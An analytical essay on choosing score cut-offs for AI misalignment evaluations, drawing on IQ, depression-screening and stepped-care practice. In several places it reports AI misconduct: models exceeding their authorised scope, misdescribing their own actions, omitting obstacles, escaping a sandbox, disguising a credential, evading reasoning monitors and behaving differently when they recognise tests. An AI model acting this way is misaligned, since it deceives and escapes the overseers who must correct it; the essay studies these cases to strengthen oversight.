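Judges often favour round numbers, so many scores can fall exactly on a cut-off. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), a different team from Bloom's, rescored stored answers from a model trained on a legal dataset. The misalignment rate was 26.9% when only answers scoring below 30 out of 100 for alignment counted as misaligned, and 42.0% when answers scoring exactly 30 also counted. If a developer set a limit of 35%, the same set of answers would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

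A judge model assigns a probability to every possible score before it gives one, so a fairly simple remedy is to average the scores using those probabilities as weights. If the judge gives a 60% probability to 30 and 40% to 20, the weighted score is 26. Weighted scores rarely fall exactly on the cut-off, and with this method the rate was 32.7% under both rules.

Moving the cut-off further has little effect on comparisons between models. Domingues and colleagues used weighted scores and two cut-offs, one for whether a response was coherent enough to count and one for whether it was misaligned. They ranked eight models under all 15 combinations of three coherence cut-offs and five misalignment cut-offs, the latter ranging from 10 to 50. The rank correlation with the default ranking never fell below 0.976, the value produced by a single swap between neighbouring models. Only the four models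 in the middle, whose scores were close together, swapped places.

The direction of a change also seems robust to the choice of cut-off. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested a training method on models that were already misaligned and recalculated the results at five cut-offs from 20 to 40. At every cut-off, more than 96% of the 75 training runs reduced misalignment. However, the most severe answers, those scoring below 20, declined less than the others. A developer who looked only at the usual cut-off of 30 would overestimate how much the method reduced the worst behaviour.

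An absolute limit is still not robust, because a stricter cut-off raises or lowers every model's rate together. This preserves the ranking but can move a model across the limit. In Domingues and colleagues' ranking, the standard deviation of each model's score across the 15 combinations was 3% to 12% of its average, except for one model that scored almost zero. At the upper end of that range, a model with a score of 0.22 could easily fall on either side of a limit of 0.20. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues recommend treating misalignment rates as relative measures, not as absolute guarantees of safety. Developers who still need an absolute limit should also fix the judge, the cut-off, the treatment of ties and the method of averaging.

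### The IQ limit in death-penalty cases

American courts have had to decide how to treat uncertain scores near a cut-off in death penalty cases. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability. It let states decide how to identify them, and several used an IQ of 70 as the upper limit.

Psychologists express the error in one person's score as the standard error of measurement:

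standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than error. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 and typically a reliability of about 0.97, so the standard error is about 2.6 points. A score of 71 therefore has a 95% band of roughly 66 to 76.

Freddie Lee Hall, a prisoner on Florida's death row, had scored 71 on an IQ test. Florida refused to consider other evidence of intellectual disability from anyone who scored above 70. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down this rule by five votes to four because it did not account for the standard error of measurement. When a score falls within the test's margin of error, the defendant must be allowed to present other evidence, such as lifelong difficulty with everyday tasks.

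*Hall* didn't settle how to combine several scores. Joseph Clifton Smith, convicted of a murder in Alabama in 1997, had IQ scores from 72 to 78, according to the Alabama Political Reporter's *Supreme Court rejects Alabama death penalty IQ case* (2026). A federal appeals court noted that the margin of error could put his true IQ slightly below 70. Lower courts barred his execution, and Alabama appealed. On 21 May, the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), stating only that it should not have taken the case. Smith therefore can't be executed, but the Court left the question of how to combine scores to the states, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual disability geography and a life or death decision* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the dismissal and wrote that the Court was "not equipped" to offer "any meaningful guidance", KEYT reported.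 Many defendants in capital cases have scores in this borderline range, according to the ABA Journal.

The statistics alone don't settle the question either. Suppose someone has five scores with an average of 75 and a lowest score of 72. The lowest score has a band of 67 to 77, which includes 70. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 2.6 ÷ √5, or 1.2 points, and a band of about 73 to 77, which excludes 70. The lowest score is a biased estimate, because it is more likely than the others to be too low. But the average looks more precise than it is if the tests share an error, for example because the person was ill at ease with every examiner. Counting 1,500 related audits as independent creates the same problem.

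Judge models are much less reliable than IQ tests. If an IQ test were only as reliable as Slater and colleagues' figure of 0.75 for sycophancy, treating their alpha as a rough measure of reliability, its standard error would be 7.5 points. A score of 71 would then be compatible with a true IQ anywhere from 56 to 86. Averaging several judges helps, by a formula that psychologists use for lengthening a test:

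reliability of the average = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where k is the number of judges and r is the reliability of one. Three judges with a reliability of 0.75 have a combined reliability of 0.90. If transcript scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error of the average is about 0.8, so a transcript with a score of 7 could really be anywhere from about 5.5 to 8.5. Even this counts only the judges' random errors, not the ones they share.

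Such bands move the sharp cut-off rather than remove it, so a defendant who scores 75 might be entitled to present more evidence while one who scores 76 isn't. But that one-point difference affects only what else a court considers, whereas under Florida's old rule it could decide whether a man lived.

### When the scale itself changes

An AI model's trait score can change overnight when the evaluator replaces the judge. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues found this with a model trained on harmless but unpopular opinions about art and music. The share of its answers rated misaligned was 3.7% with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 8.0% for the same answers with GPT-5 mini. Under a limit of 5%, the model would pass with the first judge and fail with the second. IQ scores drift more slowly. Average performance rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, so publishers periodically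 recalibrate their tests.

A developer could rescore stored transcripts with both judges before retiring the old one, then adjust the limit. But one adjustment may not suit every model. The new judge multiplied the first model's rate by 2.2. A second model, trained on harmless answers about manure and similar subjects, had its rate rise by a factor of only 1.6, from 3.2% to 5.2%. The comparison therefore has to include transcripts from the models the developer is deciding about.

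Evaluators can't always keep an old judge indefinitely, and newer ones may not support the same method. Weighted scores require the judge's probabilities. When choosing judges, Domingues and colleagues found that several recent OpenAI models returned too few probabilities for their purposes and that GPT-6 Astra rejected the request, so they used two older models.

Changes to the auditor can shift scores even more. Slater and colleagues used Grok 4.5 to audit another copy of itself for reward hacking, running 20 audits with each set-up. The average score was 4.8 with the default set-up. It fell to 1.3 when the auditor could take inspiration from a real codebase, and rose to 9.1 when it could read the summary of a related benchmark and records of how the model had behaved on it. The model and the judges were the same throughout. The benchmark's summary alone produced most of the increase, so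 a single paragraph in the auditor's instructions could change the score more than any plausible difference between two releases.

The model probably did cheat more in some of those conversations, so this isn't quite measurement error. All three scores may be accurate for the situations the auditor created. But an action threshold chosen using one of these set-ups would be meaningless with another.

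### Lower scores without a better model

A developer who tests a model repeatedly can also get a passing score by luck, without any dishonesty. Suppose a model has a true elicitation rate of 12%, the limit is 10%, and the developer keeps retraining it in ways that have no effect. Each version, tested on 100 new transcripts, has a 23% chance of scoring below 10%. After ten versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 92%. Testing the passing version again on new transcripts would usually reveal the mistake.

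New transcripts of the same kind won't reveal that a model has only learned to pass the test. If every scenario in a sycophancy test involves a user who claims to be telepathic, training might teach the model to challenge claims of telepathy but leave it just as likely to flatter a user who claims to have invented a perpetual-motion machine. The drop in the score would be statistically solid, but users with other delusions would be no safer.

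Chen and colleagues warn that repeated rounds of safety training can overfit a model to the tests that found the problem, and may even teach it to hide its misalignment. They base this on earlier work and didn't test it themselves. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which common remedies for emergent misalignment produced models that passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues from their training.

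Chen and colleagues' own results show a milder version of the problem. They built a filter to remove training examples likely to cause misalignment, using results from multiple-choice questions to decide what to look for. Filtering the chat data reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice test for all four models they compared, but the open-ended Petri audits of GPT-4.1 showed no clear advantage over leaving the data alone. The reductions on the multiple-choice test were mostly tiny, so the audits may have been unable to detect the benefit. Still, a developer who had looked only at the multiple-choice results would have been too confident in the filter.

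A familiar test can miss a change in a model even if the model wasn't trained to pass it. Many studies of emergent misalignment use the same eight questions. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on wrong answers to maths problems had an average misalignment rate of 0% on those questions. But on the larger benchmark, the models' deception rose by 31% of the maximum possible increase. If developers selected models by their answers to the eight questions, they could easily select for faults that those questions don't cover.

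The best protection is to keep some scenarios out of development entirely. These should differ in kind from the training scenarios and be realistic enough that the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. If retraining reduces the rate from 12% to 3% on the familiar scenarios but only to 11% on the withheld ones, the developer should compare 11% with the limit. Withheld scenarios become slightly less useful each time a developer retrains the model in response to their results, because those results then influence training. Developers therefore need to replace them regularly, and to run the old and new sets on the same model so that they can distinguish a change of test from a change in the model.

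## Follow-up tests and graded responses

Besides releasing or withholding a model with a worrying score, a developer can test it again, read the transcripts, or limit what it can do while staff find out more. Responses that take less effort make sense at a lower probability of a real problem, so a score too weak to justify retraining may still justify a day of reading transcripts. Clinicians take a similar graded approach to treating depression and anxiety, and researchers have tested parts of it in randomised trials.

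### A short screen, then a fuller test

The current edition of the DSM, DSM-5, comes with general questionnaires at two levels. As LeBeau and colleagues explain, Level 1 briefly covers 13 kinds of symptoms in adults, including depression, anger and sleep problems. Anyone who scores above a certain threshold on one of them fills in a longer Level 2 questionnaire about it. In *DSM 5 Assessment Measures*, the American Psychiatric Association advises clinicians not to diagnose anyone from these scores alone.

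AI evaluators could similarly use Petri for the first check and Bloom for the second. Testing 20 traits can flag about 40% of ordinary models, but that would matter less because a flag would only lead to a second test.

A second test can make a flag much more likely to be correct. Suppose 1% of models have a serious problem, and the first test has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. Among 10,000 models, the test catches 95 of the 100 with the problem and wrongly flags 990 of the other 9,900, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. Evaluators then give the flagged models a second test with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test flags about 86 of the 95 problem models and 10 of the 990 wrongly flagged ones. About 90% of the models that fail both tests have the problem.

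However, requiring a model to fail both tests means missing more problem models, about 14 of the 100 instead of the five missed by the first test alone. If the trait could cause irreversible harm, the developer should at least hold the release until the second result is in, and may want to investigate further even if the model passes the second test.

### When both tests make the same mistakes

If evaluators gave the second test to all 9,900 sound models, it would wrongly flag 99 of them. If the two tests' mistakes are independent, only about ten of those 99 also failed the first test. If 50 of them did, the share of models failing both tests that have a real problem drops from 90% to 63%. If all 99 did, it drops to 46%, and the second test alone would do about as well as both together.

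Depression screening shows how large the overlap can be. Doctors sometimes ask the first two questions of the PHQ-9 and give the other seven only to people who score at least 2. *Accuracy of the PHQ-2 Alone and in Combination with the PHQ-9* (Levis, Sun and colleagues, 2020) pooled 44 studies of this combination. The two questions alone wrongly flag 33% of people without depression, and the full PHQ-9 wrongly flags 15%. If those mistakes were independent, both would wrongly flag only 5%. The actual figure was 13%, because the answers that trigger the first flag also count towards the second score. Asking the two questions first hardly improves accuracy, but it is still useful because 57% of people can skip the rest.

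Judge models also share mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for models from the same developer, the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2). Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People disagreed a lot on a third of the pairs, so judges' errors may overlap less on blatant misconduct, but the transcripts developers most need to recheck are borderline ones.

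Better models may not solve this, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reported that more capable models make more similar errors. A judge tends to accept a wrong answer when the judge would have made the same mistake, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own family. The second judge should therefore come from a different family than both the first judge and the tested model, though this removes only part of the overlap in errors.

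Scenarios that share a style cause the same problem. Suppose every scenario in a test for overstepping leaves it unclear whether the agent may edit a file. A thousand new scenarios from the same generator will produce the same doubtful flags, whichever judge reads them. A retest should change the features that might have caused the first result, for example by stating clearly in half of the scenarios whether the agent may edit the file. Having people read the transcripts is probably the most independent check, because their mistakes are less likely to match a judge model's.

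### Severity bands

Once a patient has completed the full PHQ-9, doctors can match their response to the score. Kroenke and Spitzer, in *The PHQ-9*, proposed these bands:

| Score | Severity | Patients with a depressive disorder | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | None | 0.1% | None |
| 5–9 | Mild | 13% | Watchful waiting, with a repeat test at follow-up |
| 10–14 | Moderate | 55% | Treatment plan that considers counselling, follow-up or drugs |
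| 15–19 | Moderately severe | 91% | Immediate drugs, psychotherapy or both |
| 20–27 | Severe | 98% | Immediate drugs, and a specialist if impairment is severe or treatment isn't working |

A one-point difference can still move a patient into another band, but the consequences are smaller than with a single cut-off between no treatment and intensive treatment. The percentages also explain why the responses differ. Prescribing drugs to everyone who scored between 5 and 9 would mostly treat people without a depressive disorder, while a repeat test would be only a small burden on them.

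The ninth question on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Kroenke and Spitzer want doctors to follow up any positive answer to it, whatever the total score, even though few of these patients turn out to be suicidal. Evaluators could apply the same rule to severe transcripts. If an agent appears to have destroyed a customer's data, someone should read that transcript even if the other 999 show no problems.

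Each cut-off in a series can also have its own purpose. Bjärtå, Leiler and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Severity of Psychological Distress Among Refugees With the Refugee Health Screener*, set three cut-offs for a 52-point questionnaire given to 510 refugees in Sweden. They chose the lowest, 11, to balance sensitivity and specificity. For the higher two, 18 and 25, they wanted as few false alarms as possible while still catching at least 70% of cases. Distress was so common in this group that even a score below 11 gave little reassurance. Of the 119 people who scored that low, 69 had at least mild symptoms on other questionnaires. Likewise, a model that passes a first test may need a second if its predecessor had the problem.

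### Whether starting small works

In stepped care, patients begin with the least intensive treatment that suits their needs and move to a more intensive one if they don't improve enough. *Exploring the cost-effectiveness of a Dutch collaborative stepped care intervention* calls this move "self-correction", since regular monitoring is supposed to catch people whose first treatment wasn't intensive enough. In England's national therapy service, most patients first get up to eight half-hour sessions of guided self-help. Those who remain unwell can have up to 20 hour-long sessions of psychotherapy.

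Stepped care generally works somewhat better than usual care. Ho, Yeung and colleagues (2016), in *The Efficacy and Cost-Effectiveness of Stepped Care Prevention and Treatment*, reviewed ten randomised trials and found that stepped care reduced anxiety symptoms more than usual care did. *Economic evaluation of stepped-care versus usual care for depression and anxiety* describes a trial with older adults who were losing their sight. Within two years, 29% of the stepped-care group developed a depressive or anxiety disorder, compared with 46% of the usual-care group, but the difference in depression scores wasn't statistically significant.

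Starting everyone on low-intensity treatment may not be the best approach. Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*, compared this with matching treatment to the patient from the start. An algorithm predicted each patient's chance of recovery and recommended immediate intensive therapy for those with poor prospects. Among patients who started with significant depression, 52.3% of the matched group recovered, compared with 45.1% in ordinary stepped care. But 57% of the matched group had intensive therapy, compared with 29% of the other group, so some of the benefit may have come from more treatment rather than better matching. The clearest gain was among the simpler cases, although Delgadillo and colleagues had expected the complex ones to benefit most. *Stepped-care models for cancer symptom management*, a review of 22 studies, found no pronounced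 difference between the two approaches.

For AI, this supports taking small first steps by default, with the option to skip them when the first result is serious. Starting small is safer before release, while nobody outside the company is using the model.

### A possible ladder for an AI model

The following ladder is only an illustration, and a developer would have to choose figures for each trait.

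| Response | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Log the result and set a date for the next test | Some transcripts reach the cut-off, but the whole confidence interval is below the action threshold |
| Retest with new scenarios | The interval includes the threshold, or the rate has clearly risen since the last model |
| Read transcripts by hand | The retest also produces flags, or any one transcript appears to show severe harm |
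| Investigate the cause | Readers agree that the behaviour is real and that the scenario didn't invite it |
| Retrain | The rate on new scenarios is above the threshold, and staff have found a likely cause that training can change |
| Restrict | The behaviour could do serious harm in certain uses, and blocking those uses would prevent most of it |
| Withhold | The possible harm is severe, and neither retraining nor restrictions reduce it enough |

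The model in the opening case flattered deluded users in six of 100 conversations, so the interval for its true rate runs from about 3% to 12%. If the action threshold is 5%, the interval includes it, and the developer should retest the model. Suppose 1,000 new conversations produce 70 flags, and readers confirm 60 of them, most involving users who say that nobody else believes them. The developer has now confirmed the problem and has a clue to its cause. It might find training examples that reward the model for taking the user's side, remove them and retrain. In the meantime, it could keep the model out of mental health apps.

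The steps don't have to happen in this order. Reading six transcripts takes less time than generating 1,000 new ones, so the developer in this case should probably read the six first. A developer can also impose an easily reversed restriction before anyone knows the cause, as Anthropic did when it cut its models' live web access.

The retest needs a rule for when to stop, or the developer may be tempted to stop when the result looks good. The statistician Abraham Wald devised one in the 1940s for inspecting factory goods. The developer picks an acceptable rate, say 5%, and an unacceptable one, say 10%, and keeps a running likelihood ratio that starts at 1. Each bad transcript doubles the ratio, because bad transcripts are twice as likely at the higher rate. Each clean one multiplies it by 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95. The model fails if the ratio reaches 19 and passes if it falls to 1/19. With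 these limits, a model at the acceptable rate has about a 5% chance of failing, and a model at the unacceptable rate has about a 5% chance of passing. A model would fail if its first five transcripts were bad and pass if its first 55 were clean. If the model's true rate is 5% or 10%, the test takes about 130 to 160 transcripts on average, compared with about 290 for a test of fixed size with the same error rates.

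### Whether a fix has worked

After a fix, the developer needs to know whether a lower score reflects a real improvement. Psychotherapy researchers often answer this with the reliable change index, which Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, calculate as:

reliable change index = (score after − score before) ÷ standard error of the difference

The standard error of the difference is the standard error of measurement times √2, because both scores contain error. In their example, a patient's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a scale where higher is healthier. The scale has a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80, so the standard error of measurement is 7.5 × √0.20, or 3.35, and the standard error of the difference is 4.74. The index is the change in score divided by the standard error of the difference, 15 ÷ 4.74, or 3.16. An index above 1.96 would occur less than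 5% of the time without real change, so this patient has almost certainly improved.

The patient hasn't necessarily recovered. In the same example, healthy people average 60 and unwell people 40, so a score of 47.5 is still closer to the unwell average. Jacobson and Truax therefore require a patient to both show reliable change and cross a cut-off, which here could be the midpoint of 50.

The developer can calculate the standard error of the difference between two elicitation rates from the number of transcripts. If retraining reduces the rate in the opening case from six in 100 to two in 100, the drop is four percentage points and its standard error is about 2.8 points, which gives an index of 1.45. That isn't enough to show that the fix worked. The same drop with 1,000 independent transcripts in each test would give an index of 4.6.

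Combining the index with a cut-off gives five possible results: recovered, improved but still unwell, unchanged, worse, and newly unwell. *Approaches to denote treatment outcome* (de Beurs, Carlier and van Hemert, 2019) used these categories to classify 5,900 Dutch outpatients. At the first reassessment, 20% had recovered, 29% had improved, 43% were unchanged, and 8% were worse or newly unwell. Trained nurses and psychologists also rated each patient's progress. Their ratings mostly agreed with the questionnaire results, but where the two differed, the questionnaire result was usually more favourable. Developers should likewise check an improved score against a second source, such as human readers.

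These categories would help developers avoid calling a model fixed when it has improved but is still over the limit. But critics cited by de Beurs and colleagues point out that the index is poor at detecting deterioration, because a small decline on an imprecise test counts as no change. A developer who retrains a model to be less sycophantic and finds no reliable change in deception may have run too few deception tests.

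### Scores that fall on their own

Extreme scores tend to be less extreme the next time, even if nothing has changed. Francis Galton described this regression to the mean in the nineteenth century, after noticing that very tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. Regression to the mean can make useless treatments look effective. *The need to control for regression to the mean* explains that people tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so they would probably feel better soon anyway. Choosing patients because their scores exceed a cut-off has the same effect, according to *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies*.

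Developers choose models for retraining in just this way. Jacobson and Truax include a formula for estimating someone's true score that shows how large a drop to expect:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Suppose similar models average 5%, and one scores 12% on a test with a limit of 10%. If the test's reliability is 0.5, the model's estimated true rate is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 5, or 8.5%, so it would probably pass a second test even if retraining had no effect. A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for a test of 100 transcripts if the models' true rates have a standard deviation of about two percentage points. With 1,000 transcripts, the reliability would be about 0.9 and the estimate 11.3%. Scores also tend to improve without any real change when a developer reruns only the scenarios with the worst scores, since some of those scores were bad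 luck.

In drug trials, researchers account for regression to the mean by including a placebo group, whose symptoms also regress. AI developers can use a better comparison, an exact copy of the model from before the fix. They should run both versions on the same new scenarios and compare the results, ignoring the high score that prompted the fix.

### Lifting a restriction

Doctors use a lower cutoff to declare a patient well than to start treatment. On the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, Kroenke and Spitzer suggest a treatment plan at a score of 10 but count only a score below 5 as remission. According to I.M. Matters' *Manage diagnosis, follow-up of depression systematically* (2011), patients should also stay below 5 for more than two months, with checks monthly until then and every six months afterwards.

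A similar gap between the score that triggers a restriction and the score that lifts it would stop restrictions from coming and going by chance. Suppose a developer restricts any model that scores 10% or more, and a model's true rate is exactly 10%. With 100 transcripts, the model has a 45% chance of scoring below 10% on the next test, which would lift the restriction. If the developer lifts the restriction only for a score below 5%, the chance is about 2%. Requiring two such scores in a row, on independent tests, reduces the chance to less than one in 1,000.

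But a strict rule can keep a good model restricted. A model with a true rate of 4% would have only a 40% chance of passing both tests with 100 transcripts each. With 1,000 each, the chance would be nearly 90%. A developer who adopts a strict rule for lifting restrictions should therefore also run larger tests.

If a developer should restrict a model under the cost formula whenever the probability of a problem is above 5%, it should lift the restriction as soon as the probability is below 5%. The gap is consistent with this rule because the same score can imply different probabilities before and after a failure. A model that has already failed is more likely to have the problem than one that never has, and retraining may have taught it to pass the test, so a good score is weaker reassurance after a failure. The gap can therefore be narrower if the developer has found and removed the cause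 than if the score has merely fallen.

### Fixed rules and judgement

Developers could commit to these responses in advance or let staff decide when they see the results. The main argument for committing is consistency, because staff who have spent months on a model may excuse a score they would have called unacceptable before the test. Capacity can also influence the decision. Bjärtå and colleagues mention advice that clinics may need to adapt their cut-off to available services and resources. That is sensible for a clinic that can't hire more therapists, but a developer with a release deadline could use the same argument to avoid investigating.

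The argument for using judgement is that no rule can anticipate everything. Kroenke and Spitzer call their figures for response and remission "simple rules of thumb" that require clinical evaluation of the individual patient. A rule based on the share of bad actions would probably have missed the OpenAI model that split a credential into two disguised pieces.

Delgadillo and colleagues' trial used a compromise in which the algorithm recommended a treatment and clinicians made the final decision with the patient. They followed its advice in 90% of cases. Clinicians in the other group, who didn't see the recommendations, chose the treatment it would have recommended in 63% of cases. A recommendation can therefore make decisions much more consistent without removing discretion, though the trial didn't test whether the clinicians' exceptions helped.

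Rules also have to be practical. LeBeau and colleagues cite a survey of 1,442 clinicians in which finding standardised assessments practical was the best predictor of using them. People probably won't use a response ladder that requires a week of meetings for every flag.

A reasonable approach would be to automate the steps that take little effort and set a minimum response for the most serious results. Staff could do more than the rules require, but would need to give written reasons for doing less and get approval from someone who isn't responsible for releasing the model.

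## How developers and regulators decide now

Each time developers release a model, they decide whether its traits are acceptable, mostly by judgement. They have published few of the limits they use, so much of what outsiders know comes from decisions that went wrong or nearly did.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they said. It endorsed bad ideas, fed people's anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an account of the mistake on 2 May.

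The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and people in a small user trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results. OpenAI's guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the release process included no test for it.

The user trial was particularly poor protection because people often like being flattered, so a sycophantic model can do better in such a trial than an honest one. OpenAI thought user approval had also contributed to the flattery, because an added training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that kept it in check.

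OpenAI decided on the withdrawal because of complaints and examples from users, not because of a score, so this case is closest to a cut-off based on harm in use. OpenAI later committed to treating deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if it could measure them only indirectly and user trials looked good.

OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before releases. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, well below the latest GPT-4o's 0.145 (lower is better). It didn't say what score would have stopped the release.

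### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The first well-known case in which trait scores stopped a major release came in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but cancelled the release after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

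Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), which summarises the Journal's account, reports that the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in reporting its work to users, and that it did not always describe its own actions accurately. It also cites other reports that the model sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission and tried to use external tools in unsafe ways.

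The Journal didn't name the two evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the predecessor, lists several tests in the same two areas. The tests of scope include whether the model respects warnings and whether it leaves a honeypot (a weakness planted as bait) alone while working on difficult hacking problems. The tests of honesty towards users include one for deception in coding and another involving a broken search tool. Some of these may be the tests GPT-6.1 Astra failed, but outsiders can't confirm that from the press accounts.

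It is also unclear whether the standard was absolute or relative. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, and that it showed what the company viewed as high levels of deception. Both phrases suggest a fixed standard, but the only specific comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, and the bar may have been that model's results.

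A model's doing worse on two evaluations is, on its own, very weak evidence that it is less safe. If two equally safe models take ten independent tests, with no ties, the newer one will do worse on at least two about 99% of the time. OpenAI presumably considered how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra did, but without the scores, readers can't tell a serious decline from an ordinary fluctuation.

A relative standard is stricter when the predecessor scored better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test, based on the attack on Hugging Face, of whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. If GPT-6.1 Astra had faced the same test, a single violation would have made it worse than its predecessor, yet even a rate of 10% would have been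 a great improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. Small differences from zero are also hard to establish. If two equally safe models each had 100 runs and failed three times in total, all three failures would come from the newer model about one time in eight.

A standard of "no worse than GPT-6 Astra" looks much more lenient on another test. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the opposite order from OpenAI's own test. The Institute published this result on the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation. The examples in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) include inventing fake identities to deceive developers and using fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. A successor could match GPT-6 Astra's conduct in those simulations and still be unsafe.

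Comparing a model with its predecessor is a form of statistical deviance with a reference group of one, so it has the usual weakness that standards can drift. The decision also had drawbacks for OpenAI, which cancelled the release just before its annual developer conference. Jackson describes users promising to switch to Anthropic's models. But OpenAI said it would build later versions from the same base model while working on the faults, so it was choosing to retrain the model rather than abandon it. A false alarm would have meant a delay and some lost customers, which makes acting on moderate evidence easier to justify.

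### How GPT-6.2 Astra passed

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, has a section on "blocker deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed commentary on the card, reports that, overall, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. However, both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

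That is close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI can't have required the new model to match its predecessor on every measure of honest reporting. It may have allowed a small decline, considered omitting an obstacle less serious than misdescribing an action, or weighed all the results together. Each rule could be sensible, but they would lead to different decisions about the next model, and outsiders can't tell which one OpenAI used.

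GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that evaluations are likely to become more misleading over time, so similar scores mean developers are losing ground. For example, suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises half its tests and misbehaves in 4% of the rest, its measured misbehaviour rate is 2%. A successor that recognises three-quarters of its tests and misbehaves in 8% of the rest also has a measured rate of 2%, although it could misbehave twice as often in real use.

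There is no public evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is such a case. It had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, which is somewhat reassuring because OpenAI didn't run that test, but a model can recognise an outside evaluator's tests too.

### Reviews and risk reports

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox during research, then tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely once staff start using it. Before public release, the company adds protections against misuse and misalignment at scale. It acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

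This is a graded response in which exposure grows as evidence accumulates. OpenAI had done something similar in July with the long-running model that got around its sandbox. Before restoring limited staff access, the company added monitoring that covers a whole task rather than single actions, and gave users more visibility and control.

OpenAI also wants developers to justify continuing to train a model. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and admits that it will be difficult to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in these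 industries.

A safety case changes what happens when evidence is missing. If a rule blocks a release only when a score is too high, an untested trait can't block it, which is how the GPT-4o update got through. A safety case would have required the developer to show that sycophancy was acceptable, and the developer would have discovered that it had no test. But people have to judge whether the argument is good enough, and reviewers may disagree about that as they might about a score.

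Anthropic takes a similar approach. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and committed to publishing regular risk reports, in which it argues for an overall level of risk instead of comparing each trait score with a limit. In one of these reports, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. This approach is closest to a cut-off based on the probability of a bad outcome, but Anthropic lacks the kind of records that doctors use to calculate a patient's risk of a stroke.

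METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that claim in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

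The second criticism is more damaging, because a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. Suppose a company's methods rate 95% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones as "low risk". Someone who initially sees a 20% chance that a model is dangerous should lower that estimate only to about 14% after a low-risk rating. If the methods rated only 5% of dangerous models as low risk, the estimate should fall to about 1%.

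METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic also holds only while models aren't capable enough to do great harm. A more capable successor may be unsafe even if every trait score stays the same.

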